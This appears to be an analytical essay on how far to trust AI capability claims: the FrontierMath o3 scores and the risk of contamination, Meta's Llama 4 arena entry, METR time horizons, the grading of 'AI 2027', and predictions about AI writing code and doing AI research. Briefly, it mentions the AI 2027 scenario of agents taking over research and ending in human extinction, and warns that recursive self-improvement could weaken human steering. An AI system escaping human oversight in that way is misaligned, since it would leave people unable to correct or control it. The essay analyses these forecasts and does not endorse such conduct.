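Epoch published its own result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested that OpenAI might have used more test-time compute, a different set of problems, or a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. OpenAI's explanation for the gap was that it had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, according to Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff. Business Ghana concluded that OpenAI had not lied, since Epoch's result was in line with the lower score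 from December.

### Who could see the problems

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but its funding became public only on the day of the o3 launch, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. Epoch later disclosed the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to tell them, and got it only shortly before the launch.

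The access raised the possibility of *contamination*. A model that has seen a test's problems or answers during training can score well without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that criticised the secrecy, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Other commenters replied that this was not enough, because a company can test many versions of a model on the problems and keep whatever raises the score. This tunes the model to the benchmark without training on it.

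Later results give little sign that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems inflated its scores. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, an extra set of 50 harder problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, also did worse on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see. On the main set it scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither of this model's differences is statistically significant. The groups of problems are small and may differ in difficulty. These results also can't show whether access inflated o3's score in December 2024, when Epoch had not finished its held-out set.

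### What one percentage leaves out

The phrase "25% on FrontierMath" doesn't specify which version of o3 got that score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzle benchmark, tested o3 before its release. It said that the public o3 "is a different model" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. The table shows how much this changed the scores of three later OpenAI models. The GPT-5 results come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

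| What differed | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | GPT-5 | 29% on one attempt | 46% if any of 32 attempts may succeed |
| Limit on the text the model can process | GPT-5 | 25% with the usual limit | 29% with ten times the limit |
| Difficulty of the problems | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% on Tier 4 | 50% on the main set |
| Who ran the test | o3-mini | 11% in Epoch's test | 32% in OpenAI's test, with a programming tool |

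Epoch got the 46% by running GPT-5 on the whole benchmark 32 times and counting a problem as solved if any run got it right. That is a reasonable way to find which problems a model can sometimes solve, but someone using the model on a new problem would not know which of the 32 answers to believe. Choosing the model's most common answer instead requires no answer key, but it still takes many attempts. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* excluded scores that relied on picking the best of several graded answers.

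OpenAI and Epoch may also have used different problems. Epoch tested o3 on 290, and believed that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If all 45 stayed in the larger set, o3 would score nearly 16% on it even if it failed all 110 added problems. A change of problems could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The answer key can also be wrong. When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In June 2026 it issued a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Some errors had lowered scores. In January 2026, for example, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and it raised the scores of several OpenAI models.

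### What the score said about mathematical ability

Even a fully documented score can mislead people about what a model can do. *Don't over-update* describes how two well-informed people reacted to o3's 25% score. Its author, a former Olympiad medallist who worked at the European AI Office, was "really freaked out", and Glazer expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that requires written proofs.

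Then OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model for which it reported a score of 32% on FrontierMath. The post describes trying the model on competition problems and finding it somewhat worse than the writer had been in ninth grade. As far as the writer knew, it could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. The post suggests that problems with a numerical answer often reward knowledge and careful calculation more than the inventiveness a proof needs. Comparing these tests with OpenAI's score was not entirely fair, since OpenAI had given the model far more time than the public could. But newer models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, seven months after the o3 launch.

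The label "PhD-level" can lead to a similar mistake, because it is easy to apply a description of the test questions to the model that answers them. At the o3 launch, OpenAI showed a chart titled "PhD-level Science Questions", on which o3 scored 87.7% (Willison (2024), in *Live blog*). The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, written by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. In August 2025 Sam Altman applied the label directly to a model when he compared a conversation with GPT-5 to one with a PhD-level expert on any subject.

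A multiple-choice test can support that claim only in part, because people earn a doctorate by doing original research, writing it up and crediting earlier work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, comes closer to testing those skills. In October 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The problems had known solutions of up to 12 pages. Expert reviewers judged seven of the answers correct, but found the citations adequate in only four. A doctoral student with those results would probably have impressed the examiners but still had to revise the thesis. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November, Epoch tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Either test could show that a "PhD-level" claim is false, but only if the company first said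 which test it meant.

### Llama 4 on LM Arena

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a simpler case because the main problem was that the model version it ranked with differed from the one developers could download. LM Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version came 32nd when LM Arena added it.

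Meta's announcement called the entry an "experimental chat version", but readers could easily assume that the ranking applied to the model Meta was releasing. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. OpenAI had at least mentioned heavy computing when it announced o3's score. In both cases, the best-known score came from a system that customers could not use.

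### FrontierMath in late 2026

The leading models have now solved almost all of FrontierMath. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%. The unrounded score is 97.6%, or 40 of the revised tier's 41 private problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that about a week later Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

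The scores at that launch also varied. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the Tier 4 score of a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% within hours and was 83% the next day. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up. It also stated in the announcement that its own scores were "the maximum at any effort", much like the "aggressive" settings of 2024. Astra came well ahead in every version of the figures, so none of this casts doubt on its ability.

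The same model scored much lower on a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored 0%. The test addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce the open problems their AI solves but not the ones it fails on, so nobody knows the success rate.

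### What the 25% did to forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 during a forecasting survey, so the announcement's effect is unusually easy to see. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Among those who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than o3's announced score. Later respondents forecast much higher scores, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.

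The earlier forecasts were too low even by Epoch's stricter measurements, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch's test in November 2025. The announcement therefore moved people in the right direction, though it may have moved some too far. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 15 forecasters expected in February 2025 that the best score would be 65.7% by the end of the year. That is a small group, and its members may have had other reasons for optimism.

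Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster wants to predict when a model will solve half of the main set. Percentages cannot exceed 100, so odds are easier to extrapolate. A score of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, 10% means 1 to 9, and 50% means even odds. Assume, for easy arithmetic, that progress triples the odds every six months. A forecaster who starts from 25% expects a score of 50% in October 2025, while one who starts from 10% expects it in April 2026. In Epoch's tests, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026.

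Better models soon overtook the disputed score, which makes the dispute less important. GPT-5, which anyone could use, scored 25% on Epoch's usual settings in August 2025, four months after o3's release. An error of a few months makes little difference to someone who expects AGI in twenty years, but it matters more to the forecasters cited by Sarma and colleagues who expect it in one to four years.

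The error in the trend can be much larger, because estimating a trend requires scores measured in the same way. Anyone who compared GPT-5's 25% with the 25% OpenAI had announced for o3 would have seen no progress in eight months and might have concluded that AI had stopped improving at mathematics. Epoch's own scores rose from 10% to 25% in four months, which tripled the odds of a correct answer from 1:9 to 1:3. Another tripling at that pace would have brought the score to 50% in December 2025, three months too early. The inflated figure could therefore lead a forecaster to expect progress too soon and then, once a properly measured score arrived, to miss the progress that had happened.

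## Hours of unaided work: claims about AI agents

AI companies now sell *agents*, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. They often advertise an agent by how long it has worked alone. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had kept its focus for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. In one run the model built a Slack-like chat application with about 11,000 lines of code. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, put the same model's time horizon at about two hours.

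Both figures can be right. The model kept running for thirty hours, and it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR measures the length of tasks because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check most of the answers.

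METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures time horizons. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then has the AI agent try each task six times. Agents nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a minute or two and usually fail at very long ones, so METR fits a *logistic curve*, a smooth S-shape, to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

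If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a k of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

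The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who used it for one kind of work might therefore find it much more or much less reliable than 50%.

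### What thirty hours can mean

METR has measured at least three models whose makers advertised a long unaided run. The time horizons in the table are METR's original figures, calculated before it changed its set of tasks, as listed in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | What the company reported | METR's 50% horizon (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A customer had it rework a codebase for 7 hours | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) |
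| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Kept its focus for more than 30 hours | 2 h 2 min (59 min to 4 h 12 min) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Worked on tasks for more than 24 hours | 2 h 53 min (1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min) |

Nobody can convert one column into the other. METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a successful 30-hour run could produce what would take a person weeks. The chat application may be an example. But an agent could also spend 30 hours on something a person would finish in an afternoon, and it could "keep its focus" without finishing. METR's curve has to include failures, whereas a company can truthfully advertise its best run, and Anthropic did not say how many long runs had failed.

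The headline "AI can work for 30 hours" could describe three models with very different abilities. If Sonnet 4.5's curve were as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes, and it would complete about one in ten of the tasks that take a person 30 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 30 hours would be far more capable, though it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about five and a half hours. A model with an 80% horizon of 30 hours would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 164 hours, or about four working weeks.

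This matters when someone uses such a phrase to decide when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reconsider their assumptions once AI can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects". If a company announced that its agent had run for two weeks, officials would need to know how long the same project takes people and how often the agent succeeds to judge whether it had met that condition.

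### METR's latest figures and its warnings

Time horizons have grown quickly. METR's January recalculation put the 50% success horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, at 5 hours 20 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added both an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

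The models had become too capable for the test to measure well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR had by then more than doubled the number of longer tasks, to 31, but people had been timed on only five of them. For the other 26, it relied on estimates of how long people would take.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. The headline leaves out the success rate. METR also had AI try less clear-cut work, such as designing new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none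 of the AI-designed tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

METR warns against reading a time horizon as the number of hours an agent can work alone, or as a sign that AI can do any job that fits into that time. The people it times are new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knew the code would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

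Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and how METR times them. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is fairly reassuring for someone forecasting dates, because if horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times moves a date by about five months.

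A straight line on METR's chart can hide large differences in how much the models improved with each doubling of their time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Tasks of two minutes and of thirty were almost equally hard for AI, while longer ones got steadily harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

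The gap between test tasks and office work may be larger than any of these errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, it estimates the best 80% horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The ratio could be well off, because the 26.7 hours comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. Some staff requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, or more than two years at one doubling every four months. Even if the true gap is much smaller, choosing the wrong tasks is a greater risk to forecasts of when agents will do ordinary research work than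 the uncertainty shown by METR's error bars.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

A time horizon at a stated success rate is precise enough to forecast. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, asked for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

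The forecasters seem to have expected progress at the old, slower rate. From 2019 to 2025 horizons doubled about every 196 days. At that rate 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.7 hours by the end of December, close to what the experts and superforecasters said. Since 2023, however, the doubling time had been about 131 days, which gives 5.8 hours. (METR calculated both rates for 50% horizons, but finds that 80% horizons follow a very similar trend.)

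The final value won't be known until the year is over, but it will probably be well above the medians. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is around seven hours. This estimate is rough and comes from a different set of tasks than the forecasters were given. If it is about right, the same panel's longer-range forecasts also look late. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds that it would do so by 2028.

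Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026. Cotra expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too low. Vague wording can't explain these errors, because everyone had been told what METR measures.

### Agents that "join the workforce"

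In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The sentence has a deadline but very little else that anyone could check. Because Altman wrote "may", it would not be false if no agents joined the workforce that year. "Join the workforce" could mean replacing an employee or being one more program that employees use.

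Altman was right if his claim is read loosely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so customers presumably thought it was doing some work for them. A material change in what companies produce is much harder to find. A study that METR reported in February 2026 found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast (cited in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

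If joining the workforce means meeting an employer's standard for staff, the best evidence is against Altman's prediction even in late 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in November, including the two that led Epoch's overall index. That is one research institute's standard, and other employers may have lower ones. Altman's prediction served forecasters well if they took it to mean that firms would pay for coding agents in 2025, but not if they expected firms to hire agents instead of people. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the prediction, because Altman said "may" and gave no probability.

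### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" made many more predictions, and its authors tried to make them checkable. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI agents might take over programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, to human extinction. In February 2026, two of its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened.

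*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a *pace of progress* for each quantity. A quantity that took twelve months to rise as far as it does in six months of the AI 2027 scenario has a pace of 50%. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though they thought this was a worse guide. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%.

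| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome, as the authors graded it |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Best score 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October |
| Growth of the 80% coding time horizon | 104% of the pace of the intended curve, 66% of the pace of the published one |
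| AI agents sold as personal assistants "struggle to get widespread usage" | Correct |
| AIs "function more like employees" | Fairly accurate |

The top three rows are precise enough for anyone to grade. The time horizon should have been too, but the published graph contained an error. Actual progress was slightly ahead of the intended curve, but readers had only the published one. When GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes came out in August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that the graph's steepest line reached four hours by the end of that year.

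The bottom two rows depend on judgment, and the authors were judging their own predictions. They found most of their descriptive predictions on pace, while the numerical ones lagged. Perhaps AI products developed on schedule while the benchmarks fell behind, but loose descriptions also come true more easily. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs like Slack and Teams. The authors conceded this had not been especially common. They still counted the passage as right in spirit because people did use agents more autonomously, though an outsider could fairly have marked it half right.

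In December 2025, a new version of the model behind "AI 2027" put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the earlier version had. The forecasts have since moved earlier again. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", saw a 50% chance that an "Automated Coder" would exist. They define this as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

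| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the move in April. New models had longer horizons than the forecasters expected, and METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. So the change came partly from new models, partly from a revised measurement and partly from a new guess about the horizon required. In August the forecasters called uncertainty about that requirement one of the method's "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

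Company claims also played a part. The April update mentions that AI company researchers whom the authors respect were still predicting, in public and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the authors expected. The authors gave this a little weight. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies expected such a coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some people expecting it must count slightly in its favour.

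The forecasts moved again in November 2026, mainly because of a METR study of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. It requires AI researchers so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give them up. Both definitions are much narrower than "join the workforce", but they still depend on what a company would choose if it had to, and no company is likely to test this.

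## Claims that AI is doing AI research

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If AI comes to do most of that work, each generation of models could help build a better one sooner, and that one could speed up the next. AI companies call this *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that automation could make it harder for people to understand or steer what happens next. It adds that companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the process, because the first to automate would gain a decisive advantage.

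Forecast dates depend heavily on the speed of research. Suppose a forecaster thinks a dangerous capability is 24 months of ordinary progress away. The wait falls to 12 months if AI doubles the pace of research from today, and to about ten weeks if AI makes research ten times as fast. Nobody knows which multiplier to use. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would improve if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on it. They argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. When evidence is this thin, a remark from inside an AI company can strongly influence a forecast.

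Forecasters often use programming as a stand-in for research ability. In late 2025, LEAP's organisers asked their panel how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, as a commenter noted, and GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had already solved three between them.

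Programming is only one part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including deciding what to work on, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all" of it.

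Amodei's prediction gives an exact percentage, but "the code" could mean all the code anyone writes, the code professional programmers write or the code at Anthropic. It is also unclear whether a script that someone runs once and deletes would count. Some press coverage made the prediction bolder. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported that it covered all the code produced, and a photo caption left out the "may" in the twelve-month prediction. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with Amodei that week and expected AI to write 20–30% of code. Google was then reporting that AI wrote a little over 25% of its new code.

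The six months ended in September 2025, when Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" and added "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the stronger statement.

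Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested this defence. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, read the prediction generously, as covering only Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into a shared code base across the company, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if one-off scripts are included, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as code. Redwood's estimate is an informed guess based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It urged Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain its method.

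Redwood Research also put a probability on the prediction, taking "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance within six months. If the event had not happened by then, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Redwood expected the real figure to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after Amodei spoke, between December 2025 and June 2026.

Reports from 2026 roughly fit that estimate. In January, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who put the company-wide figure at 70–90%. In May, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported that the vast majority of people Clark met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI. Clark co-founded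 Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, but OpenAI's staff described the same change.

Amodei was therefore only months too early about his own company, but his prediction was much less accurate for the software industry as a whole. Nolan cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the American code in its sample from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Forecasters would have been right to read Amodei's remark as a sign that AI would soon write most of the code at AI companies, but badly wrong to expect the same of every software firm by September 2025.

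In January 2026 Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, but "might" and "most or all" leave plenty of room to dispute whether the prediction came true.

### From share of code to speed

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI gives little idea of how much faster research is going. If a researcher spends 30 of every 100 working hours on coding and AI removes 90% of that coding time, the same work takes 73 hours, so it goes 100/73 = 1.37 times as fast. Removing all the coding time would raise this only to 100/70, or 1.43. More generally, if coding takes up a share c of the time and AI removes a share r of that, the work goes 1/(1 − cr) times as fast.

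Having AI write 90% of the code would usually speed up the work by less than a factor of 1.37, because somebody still has to explain the task and check the result. If explaining and checking take a third as long as writing that code by hand, AI saves 18 hours instead of 27, and the work goes 1.22 times as fast.

Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive, while a commenter thought the gain would be at least fourfold. Removing 90% of the coding would double an engineer's speed if coding had taken up 56% of the job, and quadruple it if coding had taken up 83% and no time was spent on checking. Some engineers may have such jobs, but few researchers do.

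AI's share of the code can also rise without saving anyone time. A team might write 1,000 lines by hand and let AI add 9,000 lines of charts and dashboards that nobody would otherwise have made. AI has then written 90% of the code, but the team's own work takes as long as before. Redwood thinks this kind of easy-to-produce, low-value code is one reason the share rises faster than productivity.

The calculation could also be too pessimistic, since it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less effort, they may choose projects that need more of it, and some of those may be better. Still, METR's February 2026 study estimated a gain of only 4–20% for programmers, though that was probably an underestimate.

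Suppose a forecaster thinks a dangerous capability is 24 months away. If AI makes research go 1.37 times as fast, the capability would arrive about six and a half months earlier. A forecaster who reasons that AI does nine tenths of the work, so research must go ten times as fast, would expect it more than 21 months earlier.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI shared an internal goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 (*Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*; *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, 2025). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and Sam Altman called the goal "plausible". A reporter at The Information nevertheless called it a "very specific prediction". The date was specific, but OpenAI did not define "intern". Pachocki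 described the intern goal again in March 2026, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, and in a podcast that spring, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal.

| When | Who | Description of the intern | What it leaves open |
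|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki | "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | How much acceleration is meaningful |
| October 2025 | Altman | "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" | What an intern can do |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | A system "you can delegate tasks to that would take a person a few days" | How often it succeeds |
| Spring 2026 | Pachocki | A system that works on a specific technical idea, such as running an evaluation differently | How long it works alone |
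| September 2026 | OpenAI | It does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and some of them "would take a skilled researcher a few days" | How often it succeeds and how much direction it gets |

In October, Pachocki said the intern would help OpenAI's researchers work faster. The September definition covers only what the system can do. OpenAI said in the September announcement that its data fit many staff members' impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but it did not make a measured speed-up part of the test. Altman also wrote in October that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The September announcement does not mention this.

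Pachocki had said in the spring that he did not expect a system that year that could simply be told to go and improve a model, and human interns also work under direction, so the phrase "under human direction" is not clearly a late retreat. The bigger problem is that OpenAI never set a threshold for reaching the milestone. When the podcast's host asked how he would know that OpenAI had reached it, Pachocki said that an intern works alone for less time than a full researcher and needs more specific instructions. He did not say how long would be enough. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result itself.

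OpenAI's published evidence is more useful than the label. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the top tenth were each spending more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person put in, up from less than one before June. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

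The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. A researcher who keeps three agents busy all day and throws away everything they produce still adds three agent-workdays. OpenAI also tried to measure success directly by having an AI system grade the tasks researchers gave to agents, counting only tasks with checkable outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI also found that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

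Four to eight hours is at most one working day, while OpenAI's definition mentions tasks of a few days. Its intern can still meet the definition, which only requires "including" some tasks of that length and sets no minimum success rate or limit on help. Naam's rough estimate of a 12-minute 80% horizon inside OpenAI suggests that the gap between doing some long tasks and doing them reliably may be very large.

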